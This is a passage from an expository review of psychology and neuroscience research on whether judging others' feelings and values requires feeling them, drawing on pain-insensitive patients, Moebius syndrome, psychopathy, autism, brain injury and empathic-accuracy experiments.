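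The patients judged the descriptions and the faces much as everyone else did. Their ratings of the clips were lower on average and varied more from one patient to another, and the clips upset them less.

This pattern makes sense if the patients were relying on what they had learned from others. People often talk about dentistry, so anyone can know that drilling hurts, and an injured person's face shows their reaction. A silent fall provides neither kind of information. The viewer has to estimate the pain from the impact, and most people presumably get some help from their own flinch. However, nobody asked the people in the clips how much it hurt. The healthy viewers' ratings served as the standard, and these are probably the better guide, but healthy viewers might also exaggerate.

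The participants also filled in the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, a questionnaire about how readily people feel what others feel. The two groups had similar scores. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in the faces and in the clips, while healthy people's scores did not predict their judgements. A likely explanation is that healthy viewers can draw on memories of being hurt, however empathic they are, whereas the patients had to rely on their general responsiveness to other people. This partly supports the view that feeling helps, since that responsiveness is itself emotional. The patients cannot have shared the pain itself, because they do not feel pain, but they may have shared something broader, such as distress.

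In 2009 Danziger and other colleagues scanned the brains of people with the condition as they watched others in pain. Newton (2013), in *Walking a fine line*, reports that the insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded in the patients as they did in healthy people. Neuroscientists often take activity in these regions as a sign that an observer is simulating another's pain. But these patients had no pain of their own to reproduce, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions that the regions may respond to anything that seems important. A British Psychological Society summary adds that in the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that this activity compensated for the patients' inability to simulate the sensation.

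### Dulling pain in healthy people

Other researchers have temporarily reduced people's pain, which can show whether people use their present sensitivity to pain when they judge somebody else's. It cannot show whether someone needs to have felt pain at some time, because healthy volunteers already have. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues reported that people who had taken a placebo painkiller gave lower ratings to both their own pain and another person's. The hypnosis study found that reducing people's own pain by suggestion also reduced their brain responses to pain in others.

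*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (2021) found no support for a more specific version of the idea, that dulling pain in one hand reduces empathy for pain in the same hand of another person. The researchers, who had registered their predictions in advance, put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people and used their left hands for comparison. Participants believed in the gel and reported less pain in the right hand than in the left. They then looked at pictures of painful things happening to other people's left and right hands. They did not rate the injuries to right hands as any less painful, and their brain responses showed no such difference either.

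The experiment compared one hand with the other and could have missed a general dulling that affected both equally, so it doesn't overturn Rütgen's result. It does suggest that people don't judge the pain of an injured hand by using the feeling in their own matching hand. Rütgen's result concerns how much pain people attribute to others, not how accurately they judge it, because a lower rating is a mistake only if the other person is in more pain than the rating indicates.

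### Faces that cannot move

According to one account of simulation, observers slightly copy another person's expression, and the copied expression produces a trace of the emotion in them. People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis and can copy expressions only a little or not at all. They have emotions like anyone else, so studying them tests only this one way of coming to feel what another person feels.

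In the largest study, conducted online, 37 adults with Moebius syndrome identified facial expressions as accurately as 37 adults without it. Among those with the syndrome, accuracy was unrelated to how well they could make expressions. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* criticises the study for assessing both paralysis and recognition indirectly, and suggests that adults may have learned other ways to recognise expressions. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* offers some support for this suggestion. In that study, 13 nine-year-olds with the syndrome had weaker bodily responses to expressions than other children, and mild difficulty recognising them.

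Vannuscorps and colleagues gave 11 people with the syndrome five harder tests, chosen to detect even subtle problems, and compared each person with 25 healthy young adults. Two of the 11 performed normally, meaning they scored no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the healthy average on every test. These two could make only very small facial movements, and when they made mistakes, they tended to confuse the same emotions as the healthy group did.

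Vannuscorps and colleagues argue that the two people who passed are enough to show that recognising expressions well doesn't require imitating them, since if it did, nobody with the syndrome should have passed. The other nine people's results are harder to interpret because Moebius syndrome can also affect vision and other abilities. In *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, patients who had trouble with expressions also had trouble recognising faces or objects, or with basic vision.

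People can recognise emotions without facial movement, but it may still help. In *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026) tested 15 people with Moebius syndrome and 19 whose faces became paralysed later. On average, neither group did worse than matched healthy people. Within each group, though, those who could move their faces more were better at recognising spontaneous, ambiguous expressions. The researchers' statistical model predicted a score of 40% for someone with severe Moebius paralysis and 69% for someone mildly affected. Facial movement also predicted how well people with Moebius recognised clear, posed expressions, but the evidence for this was weak in people paralysed later.

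Sessa and colleagues propose that most recognition is visual, that people's own facial movements help when a face is hard to read, and that moving their faces early in life helps people learn what expressions look like. People with fully mobile faces did no better on average than the patients, which is a slight problem for this theory. The researchers reply that the tests were not hard enough, and they did find a gap between the groups when they reanalysed older data on extremely ambiguous faces. The samples are small, but the proposal would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

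People may also recognise an emotion but misjudge its strength. *Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space* (De Stefani and Sessa, 2023) reports that 11 people with Moebius syndrome saw less intense sadness, fear, anger and disgust than 33 healthy people saw in the same faces. This resembles the result from the accident clips, although the Moebius group in the 2026 study judged intensity normally. If the effect is real, it is relevant to judging values, because an observer needs to know how much something matters to a person as well as whether it does.

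People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Even if their emotions are intact, they should have trouble with the introspective step in Goldman's model, but not with theory-based inference. Sessa and colleagues measured alexithymia in their patients and found that it did not explain the link between facial movement and recognition. This rules out alexithymia as the cause of their result, but does not show that people with alexithymia read faces normally.

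### How far the patients resemble an unfeeling observer

Evidence from people with congenital insensitivity to pain comes closest to refuting the claim that judging a feeling requires having had it. They had learned enough about pain to rate a described injury normally, and could recognise pain in a face. They did worse with the silent clips, which gave them few other cues, and this supports the weaker claim that feeling makes the inference easier. Feeling seems to be one of several ways to infer what others feel, and people who lack it can often use another. SM followed an instruction, and the pain patients used general knowledge and probably deliberate perspective-taking.

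But all of these people have some feelings. Like the person who has never had vertigo, they can draw on related experiences, and the link between the pain patients' empathy scores and their judgements suggests that they do. Someone who defends the in-principle claim can accept all these results and still hold that an observer needs some feelings, though not always the matching one. Studies of patients can't settle this, because nobody has studied a person who has never felt anything.

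The patients also grew up among people who feel pain, and presumably heard from worried parents which things hurt. Their high ratings for the dentist's drill therefore fit the claim about data. A community in which everyone was insensitive to pain might never learn that drilling hurts.

People in the tests name an expression or rate an injury, which is a small part of working out what someone values. A person who has never felt pain may know that drilling a tooth would hurt badly, but not whether a particular patient would rather put up with the pain than have the injection.

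## What do psychopathy, autism and brain injury show?

SM, NK and the people who cannot feel pain each lacked at most one kind of feeling. Textbooks describe much broader differences in psychopathy and autism. They say people with psychopathy understand others well but don't share their feelings, while autistic people share others' feelings but struggle to work out what others think. If the description of psychopathy is right, understanding others accurately doesn't require affective empathy.

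Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, and often by crime. Clinicians in prisons usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. They interview the person, read the person's files, and score 20 items from 0 to 2, with a total of 25 or 30 as the usual threshold. One item is lack of empathy, so the score depends partly on how empathic the person seems to the clinician. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves intense interests or repetitive habits.

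*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Teachers had rated 21 high on both bad behaviour and callousness, a combination the researchers called psychopathic tendencies. Another 21 were autistic, 23 behaved badly without being especially callous, and 31 formed a comparison group. To test understanding, the researchers told a story about a boy who hides chocolate from a girl without realising that she can see him through a window, and asked where he would expect her to look for it. They also showed cartoons of two triangles, one of which might be tricking the other, and asked what had happened. To test feeling, they asked the boys to imagine being aggressive to another boy and to rate how much they would care about making him feel bad. The boys also rated how frightened or guilty they would feel in various situations.

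The results matched the textbook account. The callous boys reported less fear and cared less about their victims, but their scores on the understanding tasks did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. The autistic boys had trouble with those tasks but reported ordinary feelings.

But the victim question measures empathic concern. A boy who felt another's misery but didn't mind causing it would have given the same answer as one who felt nothing. The understanding tasks were about beliefs and intentions and had no emotional content. Jones and colleagues note that in earlier studies, children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble recognising fear and sadness in faces and voices. So the experiment separates caring about people from knowing what they believe, but it doesn't show whether someone can know what others feel without sharing it.

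### Do people with psychopathy understand others?

In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) gave 204 inmates of a Spanish prison the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four adjectives best describes each person's state of mind. Scores had no clear connection with psychopathy. If anything, inmates with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle did slightly better, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for age. They concluded that psychopathy neither improves nor worsens cognitive empathy.

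*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies that tested 7,463 people on tasks with right and wrong answers. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The correlation was −0.126, which means psychopathic traits account for under 2% of the variation in scores. Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the Spanish prison study, with 204, could easily have missed it.

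*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) drew on 477 records and more than 140,000 people. Samples higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations (*g*) lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a high-psychopathy sample still reports more affective empathy than about a third of the comparison group, and has more cognitive empathy than about two-fifths of it. People with psychopathy are therefore a poor stand-in for an observer who feels nothing.

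Some researchers doubt that psychopathic people have an empathy deficit. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), Larsen, McLaren and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of people whom clinicians had rated with the Psychopathy Checklist. The studies contained 1,672 results on cognitive, affective and general empathy, and 89% were not statistically significant. Studies with more statistical power had a higher share of null results, whereas a real effect should have given them a lower share. Larsen and colleagues suspect many of the positive findings are false.

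| | Evidence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flórez and colleagues | 204 prisoners, one test | No clear link | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | 42 studies, tests only | *r* = −0.13 | Not measured |
| Campos and colleagues (2022) | 477 records, various measures | *g* = −0.22 | *g* = −0.40 |
| Burghart and Mier | 72 articles, one questionnaire | *r* = −0.22 | *r* = −0.29 |
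| Larsen and colleagues | 66 studies, clinician ratings | 89% null, both kinds together | 89% null, both kinds together |

(The fourth row comes from Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, who pooled studies of people's own descriptions of their empathy.)

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. A null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect, and counting null results doesn't make that evidence stronger. Song and colleagues estimated an effect that the typical study in their pool had only about a 22% chance of detecting. If that effect were real, roughly four in five such studies would still have null results. Larsen and colleagues found that about nine in ten results were null, which is more than we would expect if the effect were real, but fewer than if there were no effect and positive results came only from chance.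 The comparison is rough, because the two reviews cover different studies and many of the 1,672 results come from the same people.

Larsen and colleagues also explain why they didn't average the results. According to passages quoted in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, researchers had left so much unreported that about half the data in a meta-analysis would have been missing or guessed. Researchers are probably more likely to leave out null results, which would make averages too large. Song and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies, and their correction made the estimated deficit slightly larger (−0.164). But such corrections rely on the pattern of published results and can't recover unreported data.

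A large deficit in cognitive empathy seems unlikely on any of this evidence. A small one is quite possible.

### Why the measurements disagree

People with psychopathic traits look worse at understanding others on questionnaires than on tests. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, gave both to 227 British adults. Those with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy lower, but they were no worse at identifying the emotions of people in photographs. Burghart and Mier acknowledge that psychopathy and empathy scales contain similar items, which can inflate the correlation between them, and this may explain part of the difference. For example, someone who agrees that other people's problems bore them will score higher on psychopathy and lower on empathy.

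The empathy questionnaire that Burghart and Mier studied also covers habits. Its perspective-taking items are about whether people tend to look at things from another's point of view, so a person who can do this well but seldom does should give themselves a low score.

Researchers have suspected that psychopathy affects reading emotions more than reading beliefs. Burghart and Mier describe a 2004 study by Dolan and Fullam in which offenders with psychopathy could tell that somebody in a story had committed a faux pas, but had less understanding of how the other characters felt about it. This pattern would fit the view that feeling helps people judge feelings. But Song and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of task across all the studies they included. Psychopathy's correlation with performance was −0.146 for thoughts and beliefs and −0.118 for emotions. They left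 out tests of recognizing basic facial expressions, though, and an earlier meta-analysis that they cite found that people with psychopathic traits do worse on those.

The choice of participants also matters. Most of the samples that Burghart and Mier pooled came from the general population, where few people come close to clinical psychopathy. In their separate analysis of clinicians' ratings on the Psychopathy Checklist, the correlations with perspective taking and concern were both close to zero. Each estimate was based on only six or seven results, so moderate deficits remain possible. Song and colleagues likewise found a smaller average deficit in prisons and psychiatric institutions (−0.107) than in the community (−0.170), but the institutional estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the community figure.

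Questionnaires may also work badly in institutions. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 patients in a German forensic hospital with 315 people outside it. The patients had far more psychopathic traits but reported about as much empathy. Their answers to the questions about concern were barely consistent with one another, so it is unclear what those answers measured.

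Psychopathy is also associated with crime. Campos and colleagues found that groups defined by antisocial behaviour had the reverse of the psychopathic pattern, with a cognitive deficit of 0.43 and an affective deficit of 0.11. Comparing psychopathic prisoners with people who have never been in prison could therefore make a cognitive deficit common among offenders look like an effect of psychopathy.

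"Psychopathy" also covers several traits that relate differently to empathy. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (Campos, Rocha and Barbosa, 2023), a survey of 515 adults, found that mean people reported less empathy of both kinds. Bold people, who are socially dominant and hard to frighten, reported less affective empathy but more cognitive empathy. The textbook manipulator, who understands other people's feelings without sharing them, is closest to the bold group. But confident people may overrate their ability to read others, and the larger 2022 analysis found almost no relationship between boldness and cognitive empathy.

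The evidence that people with psychopathy share fewer feelings is just as vulnerable to these problems. For the "performance-based" measure of affective empathy in Utanğaç and Lander's study, for instance, participants looked at a photograph and rated how much they empathised with the person in it, a rating that can't be marked right or wrong.

### Ability and habit

Drayton and colleagues (2018) at Yale tested whether male prisoners register what someone else can see even when not asked to. They showed the prisoners a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure in it. Sometimes the figure could see all the dots, and sometimes only those in front of it. Prisoners had to report either how many dots they could see or how many the figure could see.

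Most people are slower to count the dots they can see if a figure in the same scene sees a different number, even though the figure is irrelevant to the question. This suggests that they register its viewpoint without meaning to. Drayton's team found much less of this interference in prisoners with high psychopathy scores. These prisoners could still report what the figure saw when asked, and their own view interfered about as much as it did for other prisoners. The less the figure's view interfered with a prisoner's counting, the more assault charges he tended to have.

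*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, reports Drayton's interpretation that people with psychopathy can take another's perspective when it serves a goal but otherwise ignore it, which may spare them from thinking about the emotional effects of what they do. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a long argument over whether the dot task measures anything about minds. People may track what the figure sees, or they may merely shift their attention in the direction it faces, as they might with an arrow. If they only shift their attention, the psychopathic prisoners were just less distracted. In either case, knowing how many dots someone can see is very different from knowing what matters to them.

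Meffert and colleagues (2013) found something similar for sharing others' feelings. They scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men as they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. They also did these things to the participants' own hands to find out which brain areas responded. When simply watching the films, the offenders had less activity in these areas than the other men. The gap shrank when the researchers told everyone to try to feel with the people in the films. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* also reports this result.

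If activity in these areas reflects sharing, at least some people with psychopathy can share feelings on request. This complicates the textbook account, because when such a person understands somebody correctly in a test, the instructions may have prompted them to simulate that person's feelings. Their success therefore does not show that people can understand others without sharing their feelings.

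But another scanning study suggests the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 121 prisoners looked at pictures of painful accidents and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. Burghart and Mier report that those with psychopathy activated fewer brain regions than the other prisoners only when they imagined another person in pain. This study was much larger than Meffert's, and it too told people what to imagine. Perhaps trying to feel with someone is a more effective instruction than imagining that they are hurt, or perhaps moving hands are easier to respond to than still pictures, but these two studies alone can't establish either explanation.

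Cases in which people's brain responses differ but their answers don't are more informative. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two experiments on judging emotions, one with callous adolescents and one with psychopathic adults. The psychopathic adults did as well as the comparison group, although their brains responded differently. In the callous adolescents, the amygdala responded less, but the scans could not separate the boys' first reaction to a cartoon from their reasoning about it. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* reports that people high and low in psychopathic traits gave similar ratings of how much pain others were in, and that earlier studies of adolescents had found the same. These people may have reached the usual answers with less of the usual feeling, much as the patients who had never felt pain did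 when they rated the dentist's drill.

The work on habit suggests that feeling has a role that most accuracy tests would miss. Other people's feelings may be what prompts most of us to consider their point of view. SM, who could recognise fear once somebody told her to look at the eyes, had a comparable problem. An observer who was always told to work out what someone wants would not need feelings as a prompt.

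### Telling wrongs from breaches of convention

Judging right and wrong is closer to knowing what people value than naming emotions is. By about the age of four, children think that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking out of turn in class would not. The psychologist James Blair argued that children learn this distinction through feeling. They find other people's distress unpleasant, come to associate harmful acts with it, and so learn that harm is bad whatever the rules say. If he is right, someone who never found others' distress unpleasant should be unable to tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

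In 1995 Blair reported that a small group of psychopathic inmates of British secure hospitals did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they treated both as wrong even without a rule against them. One explanation is that they could not see the difference. Another is that they condemned everything because they hoped to be released.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of bad acts and told them in advance how many were morally wrong independently of any rule. This removed the incentive to condemn every act. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well a prisoner sorted the acts, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

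Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may kill one person to save several, to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and people with no criminal record. All three groups responded in much the same way, and found it worse to cause a death with one's own hands than at a distance. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not measure how much anybody cared.

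Larsen reports in *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* that a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found no sign of a "pronounced and overarching moral deficit" in people with psychopathy. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen adds that researchers are increasingly abandoning theories that psychopathy impairs moral judgement through its effects on emotion.

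These results count against Blair's claim that people need to be distressed by others' distress to learn which acts are harmful wrongs, at least if the offenders really had lacked that reaction since childhood. They are weaker evidence that a person can discover values without feeling, because a prisoner who sorts the acts correctly may, like the pain patients, have learned the answers from people who do have the feelings. The experiments also test knowledge of what nearly everyone values. Somebody could sort every item correctly and have no idea why a widow would keep paying for a phone line, which depends on what she in particular cares about. No one seems to have tested whether people with psychopathy can infer what a particular person values.

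### Autism: whose misunderstanding?

The second half of the textbook contrast is that autistic people share others' feelings but cannot work out what others think, which would mean that sharing feelings is not enough to infer accurately what is in someone's mind. Jones and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 21 autistic boys, but both parts of the claim are now in doubt.

About half of autistic people have trouble identifying their own feelings (alexithymia), compared with about one in twenty people who are not autistic. Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed in 2013 that alexithymia, rather than autism itself, accounts for the emotional difficulties that researchers had associated with autism, including trouble recognising expressions. In an earlier experiment, Bird and other colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received a painful shock. The response in the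 insula was weaker in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic.

If this account is right, averages for autistic people combine two groups, one that has ordinary access to its own feelings and seems to share those of others, and one that does not. Studies that recruit the two groups in different proportions will disagree about "autistic empathy" without any of them being wrong. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 men with high psychopathic traits and a history of violence or other crime, 20 autistic men and 19 controls as they watched expressive faces or heard laughter and crying. The psychopathic men had weaker responses than the controls to almost every expression in the brain areas that handle movement and touch. The autistic men's responses differed less from the controls', and only for some emotions, which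 might reflect a mixture of the two groups.

Alexithymia could also help explain psychopathy. Burghart and colleagues found that in both the hospital and the community, people with more psychopathic traits had more difficulty with their own feelings, and that this difficulty statistically accounted for part of their lower empathy. This fits the introspective step in Goldman's model. But the study relied entirely on questionnaires completed on a single occasion, so it can't show that one difficulty causes the other. Someone who takes little interest in feelings in general might score badly on all the questionnaires.

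The claim that autistic people can't work out what others think has a different weakness. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, described what he called the double empathy problem. When an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, researchers tend to blame the autistic person, although both have failed. Milton argued that people who experience the world very differently will struggle to understand each other.

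Edey and colleagues (2016) tested this with triangles like those that Jones and colleagues used. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to act out states such as mocking or coaxing, then asked other people what the triangles were doing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the autistic people's animations than those made by other non-autistic people. In the standard task, researchers script the animations and score answers by how well they match what the researchers intended. An autistic child who scores badly has therefore failed to understand one particular kind of author, and may or may not be bad at understanding minds in general.

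On Milton's view, autistic people should communicate better with one another than with non-autistic people. Catherine Crompton's team at Edinburgh first tested this in a study published in 2020. They arranged 72 adults in chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story and told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on. Chains of only autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more.

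In 2025 the team published a much larger test with 311 people. This time the mixed chains passed on as much information as the others, though how much people enjoyed the exchange still depended on who was in the chain.

The new result is good evidence against the idea that information passes badly between autistic and non-autistic people, and against the idea that autistic people pass it on badly in general. It is only indirect evidence about mindreading, because the task didn't require participants to infer what their partner wanted, and someone can repeat a story about a bear accurately with little idea of what the teller was feeling. Milton's claim about mutual misreading could still be true in conversations where people leave the important things unsaid.

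Even if similarity does help people understand each other, that doesn't settle whether it helps because they simulate. Two autistic people may understand each other because each can use their own reactions as a guide. But they may also have spent years among autistic friends or relatives and learned what to expect. Experienced parents of autistic children would be a useful comparison, since they have had years to learn but often can't use their own reactions as a guide.

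### Damage to the frontal lobes

In 2009 Simone Shamay-Tsoory's team reported a double dissociation for empathy, meaning that two groups of patients had opposite patterns of loss. According to Healey and Grossman's summary in *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* (2018), patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had a selective deficit in cognitive empathy. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, at the side, had a selective deficit in affective empathy and in recognising emotions. A double dissociation is stronger evidence that two abilities are separate than a single loss is, because it rules out one ability just being more fragile than the other.

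Researchers often cite this as proof that understanding survives the loss of sharing. But the patients who shared less were also worse at recognising what people felt. What survived in them was mainly the ability to follow who believes what, along with a good opinion of their own perspective-taking on a questionnaire. For the question of whether one can read feelings without sharing them, the result is closer to support for a connection than to a refutation. (It could equally be a coincidence of anatomy, as with NK's stroke.)

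Frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, shows a similar pattern. Loss of empathy is a defining symptom of its behavioural form. Healey and Grossman describe an experiment in which patients with mild disease chose endings for short comic strips. For some strips they had to infer a character's intention, and for others they had to infer what would comfort someone or how a character would respond to a feeling. The patients were impaired on both but did significantly worse on the emotional strips, although the two sets were equally difficult. In another study, patients heard stories about a faux pas. Those with mild disease were better than those with moderate disease at judging what the speaker had intended, but no better at judging how the listener felt, which suggests that the ability to judge feelings is lost early.

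That study also found that judging intentions depended on mental flexibility, as measured by a card-sorting task whose rules keep changing, while judging feelings did not. So people may need something other than general reasoning ability to judge feelings. This could be shared feeling, stored knowledge about emotions, or skill at reading faces. The disease can affect any of these, and patients often lose several together, so studies of these patients can't isolate the effect of feeling less.

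Patients with ventromedial damage don't fit the neat 2009 pattern very well either. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, review studies in which these patients often had trouble recognising emotions in faces and voices, especially fear and disgust, and had weaker physical reactions to pictures of people in pain. In one experiment, participants overheard somebody describe a personal tragedy, then played a game for money. Healthy participants gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but the patients did not. The patients seem to have lost some of their ability to understand and share other people's feelings, and some of their concern for them.

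Neurologists sometimes call the condition "pseudopsychopathy", because patients can become tactless and irresponsible while their intelligence and memory stay intact. The resemblance to psychopathy may be superficial. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging research in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024) and mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain, although Scheffer and colleagues cite a series of studies that did find one.

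Scheffer and colleagues wanted to know whether such patients are unable to empathise or just unwilling. They recruited 13 people with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 with none. On each of 40 turns, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a refugee child. If they chose one deck, they had to concentrate on what the child was feeling, and if they chose the other, they had to describe the child's appearance. Patients with ventromedial damage chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for healthy people. In a second version, participants chose between reporting their own reaction to a picture and imagining somebody else's. All three groups usually chose to report their own, and patients with ventromedial damage did so no more than the other groups.

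With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in willingness, and choosing a card in a laboratory is easier than attending to an upset relative. Scheffer and colleagues also measured only what these 13 patients chose to do, not how accurately they understood anyone, so the idea that they are willing but inaccurate rests on earlier studies of other people with similar injuries. If that idea is correct, these patients have nearly the opposite problem to the people Drayton and Meffert describe, who can take another's point of view but seldom do so unprompted.

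## Does sharing a feeling make ordinary people more accurate?

Patients and prisoners differ from other people in many ways besides how readily they share feelings, so their mistakes are hard to interpret. Experiments on ordinary people avoid some of this difficulty. If sharing feelings helps people understand one another, people who more readily share others' feelings should judge them more accurately, and bringing an observer's feelings closer to another person's should improve the observer's accuracy.

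### Following a speaker's mood

In Ickes's method, raters give each written guess two points if it matches the filmed person's own report, one if it is roughly similar and none if it is wrong. People typically score 25 to 35 per cent of the available points, so someone whose guesses were all roughly similar would score 50 per cent, better than most.

A second method uses a slider instead of words. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed 14 people talking about the best and worst events of their lives that they were comfortable describing. Each speaker then watched the film and used a slider to rate, moment to moment, how good or bad they had felt on a nine-point scale. Later, 33 students watched 20 clips each and rated how they thought the speaker was feeling on the same scale. The researchers averaged the ratings over five-second stretches and calculated the correlation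 between each student's ratings and the speaker's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The students were moderately accurate, with an average score of 0.47. Scores for single clips ranged from 0.99 down to −0.82, where the student thought the speaker's mood was improving as it got worse.

A correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a student could score well while rating the speaker's mood far too low throughout. The slider also records only how good or bad someone feels, so an observer could follow every turn in the widow's mood and never learn that she wants to hear the greeting. Ickes's written guesses come closer to showing whether an observer knows what matters to someone.

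### Do more empathic people judge better?

Before watching the clips, the students filled in the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, the questionnaire that Danziger's team gave to people who feel no pain. The students' scores barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Accuracy correlated more strongly with how expressive the speakers said they were (0.21).

Students who described themselves as more empathic followed the moods of very expressive speakers more accurately than other students did, but they had no advantage with inexpressive speakers. Zaki and colleagues suggest that an expressive speaker gives an empathic observer more feeling to share. Students could still read the least expressive speakers fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.34, so they must have been using some information that more empathic students were no better at using.

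We would expect this result if sharing helps, but it is fragile. The clips came from only 11 speakers, so one or two unusual speakers could have produced the pattern. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone shared a speaker's feelings while watching. People who call themselves empathic may simply pay more attention when somebody is visibly upset.

Zaki and colleagues thought that sharing feelings and understanding them were probably related, partly because some patients with brain damage had lost both abilities. That argument is weaker than it looked, since SM could recognise fear once she looked at people's eyes. Later studies of ordinary people have not found a strong link either. *Reading Between the Minds*, a paper on how observers use stereotypes, looks back on two decades of research and describes self-reported empathy as at best a mediocre predictor of accuracy.

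Brain scans give the idea more support. Zaki, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *The neural bases of empathic accuracy*, scanned observers during a similar task. Accurate judgements were associated with activity both in regions that researchers link to mirroring and in regions they link to reasoning about other minds. That fits the hybrid accounts of mindreading, but it doesn't show that the mirroring made the judgements accurate. Nor does it show that the observers felt anything, since mirroring in Goldman's sense is usually unconscious.

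People can also judge feelings without an expression to mirror. Rauers (2013) found that people judge how a close friend or relative feels at a given moment better than chance, even when that person is somewhere else. They might imagine the person's afternoon and feel something as a result, but they have to base what they imagine on what they already know about the person.

### Paying people to understand

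Some people may score badly because they aren't trying. To test this, Klein and Hodges asked students to infer a filmed person's thoughts and feelings (*Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*). Women did better than men when the person was a woman, but only if the women had first answered questions about how much sympathy they felt for her. When the researchers paid students for accuracy, both sexes improved and the difference between them disappeared.

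Payment probably didn't make the students much more sympathetic, so the simplest explanation is that they concentrated harder, though the experiment can't rule out that some concentrated on imagining how the person felt. It is harder to explain why the women's advantage depended on the questions. Answering them may have made the women feel sympathy, which then helped, or it may have reminded them that people expect women to be good at this.

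Trying harder doesn't help on every test. In *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity*, Hall, Blanch and colleagues (2009) reviewed five earlier studies in which payment had no significant effect on how well people read nonverbal cues, and one in which it made people worse at it. They also ran 11 experiments with 1,369 students, using several incentives, including money and the suggestion that the test reflected on the student's abilities. None of these improved performance on tests of reading or remembering faces, gestures or tone of voice. But students remembered more of what a person had said if they knew that a memory test was coming or if the researchers urged them to try hard.

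In Ickes's method, accuracy depends far more on the speaker's words than on their expression. Hall and colleagues point out that this could explain why paying people made them more accurate in Klein and Hodges's study. If so, the people who do well are mainly good listeners, and a person can listen without catching the speaker's mood.

Sharing a mood could even make people less accurate. Hall and colleagues cite experiments in which sad people were worse at reading nonverbal cues. Those people weren't sad on behalf of the person they were judging, so the experiments don't show how shared sadness affects accuracy. Still, the friend who grieves with the widow may miss other things as a result.

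### Imagining someone's view, or asking for it

Most people believe that taking someone else's perspective helps you understand them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described one of eight tests of understanding to 336 people. About two-thirds predicted that instructions to adopt the other person's perspective would improve performance, and 16% thought they would worsen it.

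The researchers ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. In the next nine, they predicted things like which films a stranger would like or which activities their own partner would enjoy. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told to imagine being the person they were judging. Those given this instruction reported trying harder to imagine the other person's perspective.

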